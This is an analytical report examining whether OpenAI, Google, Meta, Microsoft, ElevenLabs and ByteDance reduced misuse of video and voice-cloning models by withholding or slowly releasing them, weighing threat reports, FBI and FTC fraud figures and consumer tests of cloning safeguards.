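European rules required OpenAI to disclose more once Sora was available in Europe. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the first Sora among five services. Across all five, OpenAI received no orders from EU governments in 2025 to act against illegal content or provide information. The accompanying data tables cover complaints and moderation, but one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, and OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions. Calculating a misuse rate from these counts would also require knowing how many videos people made.

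A little evidence suggests that moderation was loose at first. In *Sora moderation and review*, a user describes having to report many videos while browsing the public feed of recent clips over the 2024 holidays. The user later added that moderation had improved quite a bit. This is one person's impression, and the post doesn't say what was wrong with the videos, but it fits the idea that OpenAI was still adjusting its safeguards after ten months of preparation.

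OpenAI's threat reports describe much more serious misusers, but none of the 25 case studies in the three reports it published in 2025 mentions Sora. The first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), covers surveillance, fraud, hacking and political influence, mostly through text. Some of this activity took place before Sora's release, such as a campaign to influence Ghana's election on 7 December 2024, so Sora's absence from this report is weak evidence that it wasn't misused.

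One romance-scam network shows why a scammer might not bother with a video generator. The network, apparently based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to translate and write messages. At least some of its profile pictures appear to have been photographs of real models or influencers, copied from the internet. When a target asked for more pictures, the scammers made excuses. Some conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, so the scheme apparently worked without synthetic video.

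Sora had been out for six months by June, yet the ten cases in OpenAI's next report still mainly involve text, computer code and a few images. One network, probably from China, posted a video falsely accusing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. It then used ChatGPT to generate 220 comments to make the video seem popular. OpenAI traced the comments to its own model but doesn't say how the network made the video.

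The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers the last months before Sora 2. It describes a Russian operation known as Stop News, which used ChatGPT to write a script, divide it into two-sentence pieces and turn each piece into a prompt for a video generator. The operation's TikTok and YouTube channels also featured an artificial newsreader. OpenAI concluded that the operators were using other companies' video tools, but could not tell which ones.

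The operators may have avoided Sora because of its filters, or because they knew OpenAI could watch what they did there. But they were already revealing a lot to OpenAI by writing their prompts in ChatGPT, so fear of detection can't have been very strong. For the newsreader, a simpler explanation is that the first Sora made silent videos and the newsreader had to speak. Withholding Sora from these operators would have changed little anyway. Their TikTok videos had between 87 and 63,300 views each, and OpenAI found no sign that the YouTube videos had spread more widely.

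As with GPT-2, the lack of recorded cases could mean that Sora's safeguards worked, especially against sexual videos of private people. It could also mean that Sora didn't appeal much to people who wanted to misuse it, because it cost money, had no sound and, as OpenAI admitted at launch, often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions.

Misuse may also have happened without anyone connecting it with Sora. OpenAI can see what its users request, but it often can't see what they do with the result. A victim or journalist may have the video but be unable to trace it if it has lost its watermark and metadata, because only OpenAI's staff could use the company's search tool. The threat reports focus on organised networks, so someone who used Sora to humiliate a neighbour would be unlikely to appear in them. The published record is therefore reasonable evidence that Sora did not become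 a major tool for the influence operations OpenAI investigated, but much weaker evidence about harassment and other small-scale abuse.

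## What came of holding back voice-cloning models?

OpenAI was more cautious with cloned voices than with video. It released Sora to the public ten months after announcing it, but never gave Voice Engine an equivalent launch, even though it had built Voice Engine more than a year before it announced Sora. Meta and Microsoft published research on powerful voice models but did not release the models. ElevenLabs, a start-up, let anyone clone a voice from January 2023. Comparing these companies is more informative than looking at Voice Engine alone, although they also differed in size, customers and reputation.

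### Voice Engine's long preview

Voice Engine can copy a voice from a 15-second recording. Like Sora, it generates its output by diffusion, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). OpenAI first developed it in late 2022 and began demonstrating it to senior policymakers in the summer of 2023.

OpenAI released its Voice Engine model but didn't let the public use it to clone new voices. From September 2023, the model supplied ChatGPT's spoken replies. From November, developers could use six preset voices, each based on a 15-second sample from a professional actor.

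OpenAI then planned to offer the cloning feature on 7 March 2024 to 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which drew on reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI had already named the product Custom Voices and set prices. It postponed the launch and presented the model publicly on 29 March, when only about ten developers had access. According to The Japan Times (2024), a spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers.

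The partners had good uses for the model. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) described how HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's own voice, and how Livox gave people who cannot speak a choice of natural-sounding voices. Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, used audio from a video recorded for a school project to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

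Partners had to get explicit, informed consent from anyone whose voice they copied and tell listeners the voice was artificial. They could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right. They also could not build tools that let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model.

The ban on user-made voices was probably the strongest of these protections, because it kept anonymous people from using the cloning feature. But OpenAI could learn little about misuse from such partners or from the artists it invited to use Sora.

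BGR found Voice Engine still in limited preview in May 2025, more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was learning from its partners how to make the model safer and more useful, and listed applications from speech therapy to video game characters, but named no risk that the preview had uncovered. OpenAI's two posts in 2024 didn't include the number of voices partners had created, the number of rules they had broken or the share of watermarks that survived editing. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging what OpenAI learned from the extra year.

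### What OpenAI sells in 2026

OpenAI now sells cloned voices, under restrictions. In December 2025 it announced broader access to Custom Voices for uses such as customer service and brand characters (Salama, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). That was 21 months after the preview and about three years after OpenAI built Voice Engine. The cloned voices run on newer models, and only "eligible customers" can create them. In September 2026, companies still had to apply through the sales team (OpenAI, 2026, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

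OpenAI's guide for developers describes a consent check with two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, stating that they own the voice and allow OpenAI to make a synthetic version of it. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or if the two voices don't match. An organisation can create at most 20 voices from recordings.

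The check closely resembles one OpenAI proposed in March 2024, when it said any broad release should include a way to verify that speakers were knowingly adding their voices. OpenAI also wanted a "no-go" list to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The developer guide doesn't mention such a list, though a working consent check makes one less necessary.

OpenAI thus had the main idea for its safeguard when the public preview began. By March 2025, the audio-editing company Descript was also requiring a recorded consent statement. OpenAI may have needed the time to make the voice matching reliable, but the guide gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how much the wait improved it.

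Spoken consent also excludes some of the people who could benefit most. Lifespan's patient had lost fluent speech, so she might not have been able to read the required sentence aloud. The guide describes no alternative for people in her position, although OpenAI could make exceptions for individual customers.

Since July 2026 OpenAI has also offered GPT-Live, a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), red teamers tested the models without their outer safeguards and found that they followed OpenAI's rules on cloning and impersonation by default, which let the company concentrate on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance. At the end of July OpenAI added hidden watermarks to GPT-Live audio and extended its public verification tool to audio files, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The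 tool may help a journalist check a recording, but it is much less useful to someone who has just answered a phone call.

### The delay to GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI faced the problem of voice cloning again with GPT-4o, which can take in and produce speech directly. It demonstrated the model's voice mode in May 2024 and planned to give it to a small group of subscribers in late June. On 25 June it postponed that test by a month. 9to5Google (2024) reported that OpenAI wanted to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, but also to improve the user experience and prepare its computers for millions of users. The small test began at the end of July, and OpenAI started giving the feature to all Plus and Team subscribers on 24 September, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.

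Most of the outside testing came before the public knew about the voice mode. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They worked from early March to late June, and the public demonstration came in May, about ten weeks after they started. The group grew from 10 people testing early versions to 65 testing nearly finished ones, and in the last phase they used the same iPhone app that customers would use.

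OpenAI had been withholding a dedicated voice-cloning product for more than a year when testing showed that its next voice model, GPT-4o, could clone people's voices by accident. The model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice without being asked. The same network processes the user's speech and generates the reply. To give the model a preset voice, OpenAI includes a sample of that voice in the model's instructions and trains it to match the sample. The user's speech is also part of the conversation, so the model can presumably match that voice by mistake.

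OpenAI responded by allowing only preset voices, which it had made with actors. It trained the model to keep to the chosen voice and added a separate classifier that monitors the model's speech in real time and stops the conversation if the voice changes.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice, a recall of 100%. Its precision was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. OpenAI doesn't say how many recordings it tested, so the true miss rate is uncertain. It could still be as high as 3% if the test included 100 departures, or about 0.3% if it included 1,000. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might cut off some conversations unnecessarily, especially those not in English.

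GPT-4o's system card shows progress more clearly than Sora's because it compares early and finished versions on some tests. The early model correctly refused 83% of requests to identify a speaker by voice, and the released model refused 98%. Its score on requests it was supposed to answer, such as naming the speaker of a famous quotation, also rose from 70% to 83%. These gains came from the whole development process, so they don't measure the effect of the delay, but they do show that safeguards can be strengthened without blocking more legitimate requests.

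Restricting GPT-4o to preset voices removed the most obvious way to impersonate a chosen person, since users couldn't upload a recording for it to copy. A preset voice still caused a dispute over likeness. Days after the May demonstration, OpenAI withdrew the voice, called Sky, because listeners thought it sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson. OpenAI said it belonged to a different actress.

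### The models that Meta and Microsoft kept

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, which could match a speaker's voice from a two-second sample. Meta said it was withholding the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. A year later, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E 2, which they reported had matched human recordings on two standard tests of speech quality. Microsoft described it as pure research and had no plans to put it in a product or widen access. Neither company offered its model to partners or promised a later release, so these were not delayed launches in the usual sense.

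Both companies published their methods, however. Meta trained Voicebox by hiding part of a recording and having the model fill the gap, using the surrounding sound and a transcript. To clone a voice, a user gives the model a short recording of it as the surrounding sound and has the model fill the gap with a new sentence. Microsoft's VALL-E models turn speech into a sequence of numerical codes. Given the codes for a few seconds of someone's voice, the model predicts which should come next, much as a language model predicts the next word. VALL-E 2 improved on the first version partly by making the model less likely to get stuck repeating codes.

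Outsiders reproduced both approaches. In August 2023, nearly a year before Microsoft presented VALL-E 2, independent developers published trained weights for their own version of VALL-E X, a multilingual model in the same family. Voicebox's gap-filling method took longer to spread. In 2024 Microsoft researchers based a simpler system, E2 TTS, on it. A group led by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University then developed that design into F5-TTS and published the weights in October, 16 months after Meta announced Voicebox.

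The developers trained these imitations on different data, and the results could be worse than the originals in some languages or with some voices. Withholding the weights therefore delayed access to similar models somewhat and may have kept the best quality out of reach for a while, though deceiving someone over a poor telephone line doesn't require the best quality.

### ElevenLabs' open launch

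ElevenLabs opened a trial version of its service to the public in January 2023, a few months after OpenAI had built Voice Engine. Within days, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were posting fake recordings of celebrities reading racist and violent material. ElevenLabs acknowledged a growing number of misuse cases and said that free, anonymous accounts had produced almost all the malicious material. It began requiring a subscription for voice cloning and released a tool to detect audio made with its own models.

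The company later added more controls, blocking attempts to clone some politicians' voices and requiring users of its more realistic cloning service to pass a spoken identity check. According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, the company also partnered with Reality Defender, which makes software for detecting fakes.

ElevenLabs learned in a week how anonymous strangers behave when voice cloning is free, which Voice Engine's preview was badly suited to reveal. But this harmed the people whose voices the forum users copied. A short trial restricted to paying, identifiable users might have prevented much of the early abuse. ElevenLabs could have run one from the start, since it introduced the payment requirement almost immediately after the abuse began.

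The subscription may have discouraged pranksters, but it didn't stop more determined users. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a voice like President Joe Biden's urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording, and Carpenter said it took less than 20 minutes. The security company Pindrop concluded that Carpenter had probably used ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible.

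The account ban came only after the calls had gone out. Biden won the primary anyway, through write-in votes. Kramer said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

The robocall might have influenced OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that New Hampshire's investigation was still ongoing when the company announced Voice Engine in March. OpenAI said that voice cloning was a particular concern in an election year, but it didn't mention the robocall as a reason for cancelling the larger release. Withholding Voice Engine also wouldn't have prevented the call, because Carpenter didn't need it.

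### The 2025 test of cloning products

A year after the Voice Engine preview, other companies' safeguards were still weak. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six well-known services. It reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

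| Product | What the company required before cloning | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar declaration | No technical check of consent |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | No technical check of consent |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar declaration | No technical check of consent |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar declaration | No technical check of consent |
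| Resemble AI | A recording made on the spot | Testers got around it easily |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Somewhat effective |

NBC Miami reported these differences and noted that Descript's consent statement was hard to fake without another cloning service. Careless companies can therefore weaken the protection that a careful one offers. Descript had the best consent check, but it was also one of four companies that, according to Claburn, opened accounts for anyone who gave a name and email address. A ban from any of the four would therefore be easy to evade.

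The test measured what a customer must do before cloning a voice. It didn't measure how well the companies monitor users afterwards, and ElevenLabs had added several controls of that kind. It also can't show how often customers clone voices without permission. But it is good evidence that anyone refused access to Voice Engine in early 2025 could find another hosted product with few barriers.

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against Speechify. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes new tests of the service. Speechify now displayed a script for the speaker to read but didn't check whether they had read it. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who hadn't licensed his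 voice. They had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall, two and a half years after the original.

The federation wants regulators to punish Speechify, so it had an incentive to choose alarming examples, but its testers showed that the product would complete them. They also had synthetic voices read typical scam scripts about an unpaid delivery fee, a tax demand, a boss asking for gift cards and a grandchild needing bail. Only the last two depend on sounding like a particular person. A fake tax official can use any confident voice, so much telephone fraud could continue even with a perfect consent check.

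Big AI companies have also entered the market. xAI, for instance, lets customers create a voice from a clip of up to 120 seconds.

### Voice models that anyone can download

People could also clone voices without any company's permission. Tortoise, an open-weight model from 2022, could imitate a speaker from a few short clips. Coqui, a German start-up, published XTTS in 2023 and advertised that its second version needed only six seconds of audio. Coqui announced in January 2024 that it was shutting down, but its model remained available to download. So by the time OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, people could still have cloned voices even if every hosted cloning service had shut down.

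Developers have since made such models easier to use. MyShell and researchers at MIT published OpenVoice around the start of 2024, and F5-TTS followed that autumn. Resemble AI, whose hosted service Consumer Reports had tested, released Chatterbox in May 2025. Chatterbox adds a hidden watermark to its output, but anyone running the software can remove that step. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS, which it said could copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

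Microsoft provides the clearest example of a withdrawal. In August 2025, little more than a year after deciding not to release VALL-E 2, it published VibeVoice, an open-weight model for long recordings with up to four speakers. Microsoft had built in a hidden watermark and a spoken notice that the audio was artificial. Within two weeks it disabled the project's code page, saying it had found people using the tool in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose.

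By the time Microsoft closed the page, other people had copied the code and weights, and they put them online again. Microsoft later reopened the page without the code for generating speech, but that did nothing about the copies. Microsoft didn't say what the users had done or how many were involved, so the case is little evidence of how much harm was done. Still, Microsoft had less than two weeks before its decision to release the model became practically irreversible.

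### What the fraud figures can show

The best official figures on AI-related fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims in the United States. The centre first counted AI-related complaints separately in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. They made up about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints about internet crime and 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses.

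Voice cloning accounted for a small part of even that. The clearest category is the distress call, in which a scammer pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to distress scams that used AI and $19 million to AI-assisted romance scams, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). AI-related losses to investment fraud were far larger, at $632 million out of $8.6 billion for all investment fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some of those schemes faked celebrities, so they may have used cloned voices too.

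| Type of fraud, United States, 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion |
| Tech-support and government-impersonation fraud | More than $2.9 billion |
| All complaints mentioning AI | $893 million |
| Investment fraud mentioning AI | $632 million |
| Romance fraud mentioning AI | $19 million |
| Distress calls mentioning AI | More than $5 million |

The second row comes from the FBI (2026) report itself, which describes an industry of call centres, many of them in India, that defraud Americans by telephone. Victims filed more than 80,000 complaints about tech-support and government-impersonation fraud, and their losses were almost 600 times those in the distress-call category. Some callers may have used AI, but a person can read a script without it, and fraudsters were running call centres like these long before voice cloning was cheap.

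The AI figures are probably too low, as the FBI has said. Victims who never realise that a voice was artificial won't mention AI in a complaint, and many victims won't complain at all. But some people may blame AI for a convincing human impersonator, which would push the figures up, and nobody can check whether a voice was cloned if the call wasn't recorded.

More importantly for judging Voice Engine, these figures don't show which tool was used, and victims seldom know. The FBI also didn't publish comparable AI totals for earlier years, so we can't compare losses before and after any company's release.

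The FTC's figures are even less specific. The agency received over a million reports of impostor scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, nearly 20% more than the year before (FTC, 2026). It attributed a 40% rise in reports of government impostors partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. The total therefore includes many scams that didn't need a voice, so it can't show the effect of voice cloning.

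Losses to government impersonation doubled from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025, according to FBI figures that the Consumer Federation of America cites. Cheap cloning tools and the toll messages both spread during those two years, and neither set of figures separates their effects.

### What withholding achieved

Withholding Voice Engine almost certainly reduced misuse of the model itself. There is no well-known case of fraud or political deception involving its cloning feature, while people abused ElevenLabs's within days of its opening. The technology was comparable, and the simplest explanation for the difference is that the public could use ElevenLabs's cloning feature but not Voice Engine's.

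Holding back Voice Engine probably had very little effect on fraud as a whole. ElevenLabs had been open for 14 months when OpenAI announced its preview, and downloadable models were already available. The Biden recording had also shown that existing tools were good enough for phone calls. Voice Engine's main advantage might have been its price, which TechCrunch reported was well below that of ElevenLabs, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), but a few dollars' difference hardly matters to someone who hopes to steal thousands.

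If an unrestricted Voice Engine had doubled the reported losses from AI distress calls in 2025, it would have added about $5 million, or 0.02% of all reported internet-crime losses. Doubling is a generous assumption, given the alternatives. If victims reported only a twentieth of what they lost to these calls, the actual increase would have been about $100 million. That would be serious harm to thousands of families, but still a small part of telephone fraud.

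The risk of casual impersonation is a stronger argument for OpenAI's caution. BGR worried that ordinary ChatGPT users might clone a friend's voice for fun, and pointed to the fake pictures people made when ChatGPT gained a better image generator. A student who would never look for a specialist cloning service might well try voice cloning in an app they already use. If the recording humiliated a classmate but cost nobody money, the FBI and the FTC probably would not count it. Withholding the model may have prevented much of this abuse, but nobody has measured the effect.

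OpenAI also hoped that the preview would encourage others to prepare, for example by no longer using voices as passwords for bank accounts. It influenced its competitors less than it might have wanted. A year after it published its proposal for verified consent in March 2024, most of the leading services that Consumer Reports tested still asked customers to tick a box to confirm consent.

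## What did other companies do with the video models they held back?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also showed video generators that most people couldn't yet use. Google gradually widened access to its Veo models, citing safety as one reason. Several other models appeared as research papers rather than products. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 reached users outside China late, mainly because film studios objected to it. Only Veo's gradual release closely resembles Sora's, though the other cases can also look like caution from the outside.

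| Model | Developer | First shown | How it first appeared | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Video | Meta | September 2022 | Research paper | Movie Gen paper, two years later |
| Imagen Video | Google | October 2022 | Research paper and sample videos | Google withheld the model and code, then built on the work for Veo |
| VASA-1 | Microsoft | April 2024 | Research paper | VASA-3D paper, December 2025 |
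| Veo | Google | May 2024 | Private preview with a waiting list | Veo 2 |
| Movie Gen | Meta | October 2024 | Research paper | Public test prompts and sample videos |
| Veo 2 | Google | December 2024 | Waiting list for adults in the US | Veo 3 |
| Veo 3 | Google | May 2025 | Product launch | Veo 3.1, October 2025 |
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | February 2026 | Open test in China | New limits within three days, release abroad in March |

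### Models shown as research

Google's Imagen Video made clips of about five seconds by turning a prompt into a tiny, blurry video of 16 frames, then using further models to add frames and detail. Stuff (2022) reported in October 2022 that Google was withholding it over fears of misuse. Google Research said on its project page, *Imagen Video*, that in internal trials, filters on prompts and finished videos could remove much of the explicit and violent content, but social biases and stereotypes were harder to detect. Google said it would not release the model or its code until it had dealt with these concerns, but it set no date and named no test the model would have to pass.

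Google later listed Imagen Video among the projects that Veo built on. When it tested Veo 3 in 2025, it found that the model tended to show people with lighter skin if the prompt didn't specify race. Google released Veo 3 anyway, although bias had been one reason it kept the much less capable Imagen Video private in 2022. Google may have decided that the remaining bias was tolerable, or competition may have made it willing to tolerate more.

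Meta's researchers published their methods. *Make-A-Video* (Singer, Polyak and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that learned what things look like from captioned pictures and how they move from videos without captions. Other developers could learn from the paper that they didn't need a huge collection of captioned videos. After presenting *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta also released test prompts with the videos that its own and other models had made from them. Google evaluated Veo 3 on these prompts, 1,003 for silent video and 527 for video with sound. Samples like these let a rival compare quality without running Movie Gen, but they don't show how a model responds to someone trying to misuse it.

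Microsoft's *VASA-1* (2024) makes a face appear to speak in time with a recording. The researchers acknowledged that people could use it for impersonation and trained a detector that distinguished its videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. They took the same approach with *VASA-3D* (2025), which builds a three-dimensional talking head from one picture, and reported that adding its output to the training data made forgery detectors work better on other fakes too. Research on an unreleased model therefore benefits defenders by giving them examples before similar fakes are common. But the 97.8% applies only to VASA-1's own videos, and the detector may do worse on another company's fakes or on copies that a social network has compressed.

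A lack of known abuse of a research model is almost no evidence of how well its developer tested it, because the public had little chance to abuse it.

### How Google widened access to Veo

Google announced Veo in May 2024, three months after OpenAI announced Sora. According to Google's *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, selected creators could use Veo in VideoFX, an experimental online tool, and others could join a waiting list. The actor and filmmaker Donald Glover and his studio tried it on a film project. Google said such collaborations would help it improve how it designed and deployed its technology.

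Veo 2 followed on 16 December, a week after Sora's release. Google wrote in *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3* that it had been "intentionally measured" in expanding access so that it could find and fix problems with quality and safety. A spokesperson also said that Veo 2 would come to Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers, once the company could run it at sufficient scale, according to Digital Trends. Early access was limited to adults in the United States, according to Tom's Guide's *How to get on the Veo 2 waitlist*. Google's motives were therefore much like OpenAI's, and it is just as hard to say how much of the wait was due to safety.

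Google announced Veo 3 on 20 May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Veo 3 and Imagen 4 Generative AI Models* (2025), and released it the same month. A year had passed since the first Veo, but Veo 3 had no long public preview of its own. Google could reuse its filters and the lessons of earlier previews. However, Veo 3 could generate sound, including speech, which testers of the silent Veo 2 couldn't have checked for problems. The year since the first Veo therefore reflects Google's experience with video generators more than its testing of Veo 3.

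### What Google published about its tests

Google tested the models at several stages. During development, a classifier examined each prompt and video together, much as OpenAI's customised GPT filter did for Sora. Google's example of a harmful combination is the phrase "image of a pig" with footage of a person from a marginalised group. A separate team then ran its own tests with prompts kept apart from those used in development. The separation matters because developers who know the test can improve the score without making the model much safer. Red teamers looked for new kinds of failure, and an internal council reviewed the results before release.

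Google also gave outside groups a version of Veo 2 before general access began. The groups came from universities, civil society and business, according to *Veo*, Google's technical report on the model. Google paid them, but they designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently. Google describes how the groups worked but not what they found. The *Veo 3 Tech Report* has no similar section, although Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) mentions external red teamers.

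Google's published results are vague. For Veo 2, it reported "low violation rates across all categories" when its filters were on. For Veo 3, it said it had found violations and potential for abuse, and had fixed "specific issues" before launch. It didn't say which issues, how many prompts it had tried or what share got through. Google was more precise about bias, which it tested by generating 16 videos for each of 140 professions. OpenAI's scores for Sora left out important categories, but they at least give outsiders some numbers to question. Google's reports don't include enough detail to tell whether Veo 3's filters worked better or worse than Sora's.

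Google disclosed more about the risk of deepfakes. It found that Veo 2 could turn a photograph into a "quite good" deepfake, and reached almost the same conclusion about Veo 3. Both times, it added that specialised deepfake tools gave better results and more control, particularly over speech. That comparison helps in judging how much Veo adds to what a determined misuser can already do, but, as with voice cloning, it is less reassuring about casual misusers.

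Veo 3's weaknesses also reassured Google somewhat. The model tended to produce dramatic camera angles and frequent cuts, which made it hard to create the plain, low-quality footage that would suit a coercive video, and small errors often showed that its videos were fake. But Google was also trying to remove such errors, so this protection could disappear with the next version. The Veo 2 report had already warned that invented footage of weapons might look plausible to non-experts and cause disruption, even if experts could easily expose it. Most people who see such a clip online will not be experts, and some may act on it before anyone corrects it.

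### SynthID, the hidden watermark

Google's main safeguard for a deceptive video that gets past the filters is SynthID, a watermark made of changes to the picture that are too slight for viewers to notice but that Google's software can recognise. Google applied it to every Veo clip made in VideoFX from the first day of the preview, and later to Veo 2 and Veo 3. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it remains when someone strips out the file's metadata, which would remove C2PA information.

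A missing SynthID mark doesn't prove that footage is real, because another company's generator may have made it. Google calls SynthID a partial answer to deepfakes, which seems right. It would do little for a student whose classmates are sharing a humiliating video they already know is fake. Google doesn't say in its two technical reports or the Veo 3 model card how often the mark survives cropping, compression or filming from a screen.

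Google published the Veo 3 model card three days after announcing the model, so the card couldn't describe what the public went on to do with the model. SynthID could help Google count abusive clips later, since it can identify Veo's videos after they leave Google's services. The launch documents contain no such count, so they can't show whether a year of gradually widening access made Veo 3 safer in public use.

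### Seedance 2.0 and the limits that followed complaints

ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to testing in China on Saturday, 7 February 2026. Two days later Pan Tianhong, a popular Chinese video maker, showed that the model could recreate his voice and office, and show him from behind, when given a single photograph. TechNode (2026) reported that he hadn't supplied any recording of his voice. The model may have learned these details from the many videos Pan has published. If so, it would be able to imitate other well-known people in the same way, but probably not a private person with little footage online.

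Within three days of opening the test, ByteDance responded by suspending the feature that generated a voice from a face, blocking uploads of celebrities' faces and requiring users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves, as TechNode and Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reported. By the official launch on 12 February, using a real person's portrait required identity verification or legal authorisation, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026).

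Hollywood's complaints came next. Disney accused ByteDance of treating its characters as "public-domain clip art", and Paramount Skydance also sent a legal demand, according to Euronews (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the unauthorised use of its members' voices and faces. ByteDance promised on 15 February to strengthen its safeguards but didn't say how. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, then sent its own letter, complaining that social media had filled with copies of its members' characters within a week, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

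In mid-March, sources close to ByteDance confirmed that it had paused the global release of Seedance 2.0 because of the copyright dispute, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). But by 25 March the company was extending the model to more countries through its video editor CapCut, and the model reached the United States on 7 April.

According to CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026), the company blocked videos made from pictures or footage of real faces for this release, added filters against copyrighted material and put a hidden watermark in the output. It already used visible labels and C2PA metadata. The Next Web (2026) called the block on real faces a direct response to February's deepfake controversy. The timing suggests the studios' letters led to at least some of the copyright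 filters, but the reason for the hidden watermark is less clear.

ByteDance also had an outside company red-team the model before the international release, so the delay, which was mainly over copyright, left some time for safety testing. In August it signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association to keep strengthening its copyright protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reported that Seedance 2.5, released in July, already included copyright protections.

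Public pressure can evidently produce safeguards quickly, but it favours people with an audience or a legal department. Pan's post drew millions of views, and the studios could threaten a lawsuit. Someone whose former partner had made a degrading video of them would have had much less influence over ByteDance.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a test in which ByteDance asked evaluators to tell the model's videos from real ones. ByteDance used the results to improve how the videos looked. It could also have used them to learn how easily the model would fool people and which kinds of scene needed stricter filters.

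### Did longer testing go with less abuse?

Google let people into Veo gradually, while ByteDance opened Seedance 2.0 to testing in China and faced serious complaints within days. This is weak evidence that holding a model back reduces misuse, and what happened after Veo 3's launch weakens it further. It is unclear how long ByteDance had tested Seedance 2.0 in private, and many of the complaints concerned copyright. Such complaints are more likely to become public than those about intimate abuse, because studios look for copies of their characters and publicise what they find, while victims of abuse often have good reason to keep quiet.

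The audiences also differed greatly in size. CapCut reported more than 400 million monthly users in 2026. Google's Gemini app had about as many when Veo 3 came out, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56*. Those figures cover everyone who used the apps, not just people who made videos. Still, suppose one user in 100,000 would try to make a harmful fake of a real person. An audience of 400 million would include 4,000 such people, but a preview with 1,000 users would probably include none, so the preview would look safer even if its filters were worse.

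A more convincing generator is also likely to attract more misusers, whatever its developer did before launch. In April 2026 Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking on Arena, a site where people compare the output of two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. Its lead of 79 points over the best version of Veo 3.1 implies that voters would choose Seedance about 61% of the time. There are too few public products to separate the effect of testing from the effects of audience, quality and date.

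The Seedance 2.0 case suggests that the choice of testers can matter more than the length of the test. Pan revealed a serious problem within three days, using one photograph. A small private trial with a few well-known video makers might have found it just as quickly, and ByteDance could then have added its identity check before opening the model to anyone else.

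## What changed when Sora 2 launched without a long preview?

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, the same day it announced the model. It had released the first Sora almost ten months after announcing it, so Sora 2 is the closest available example of what happens when a company skips the long public preview. Misuse of Sora 2 became visible within about a week. But Sora 2 also had sound, was free and came with its own social network, and these changes probably affected misuse more than the missing preview did.

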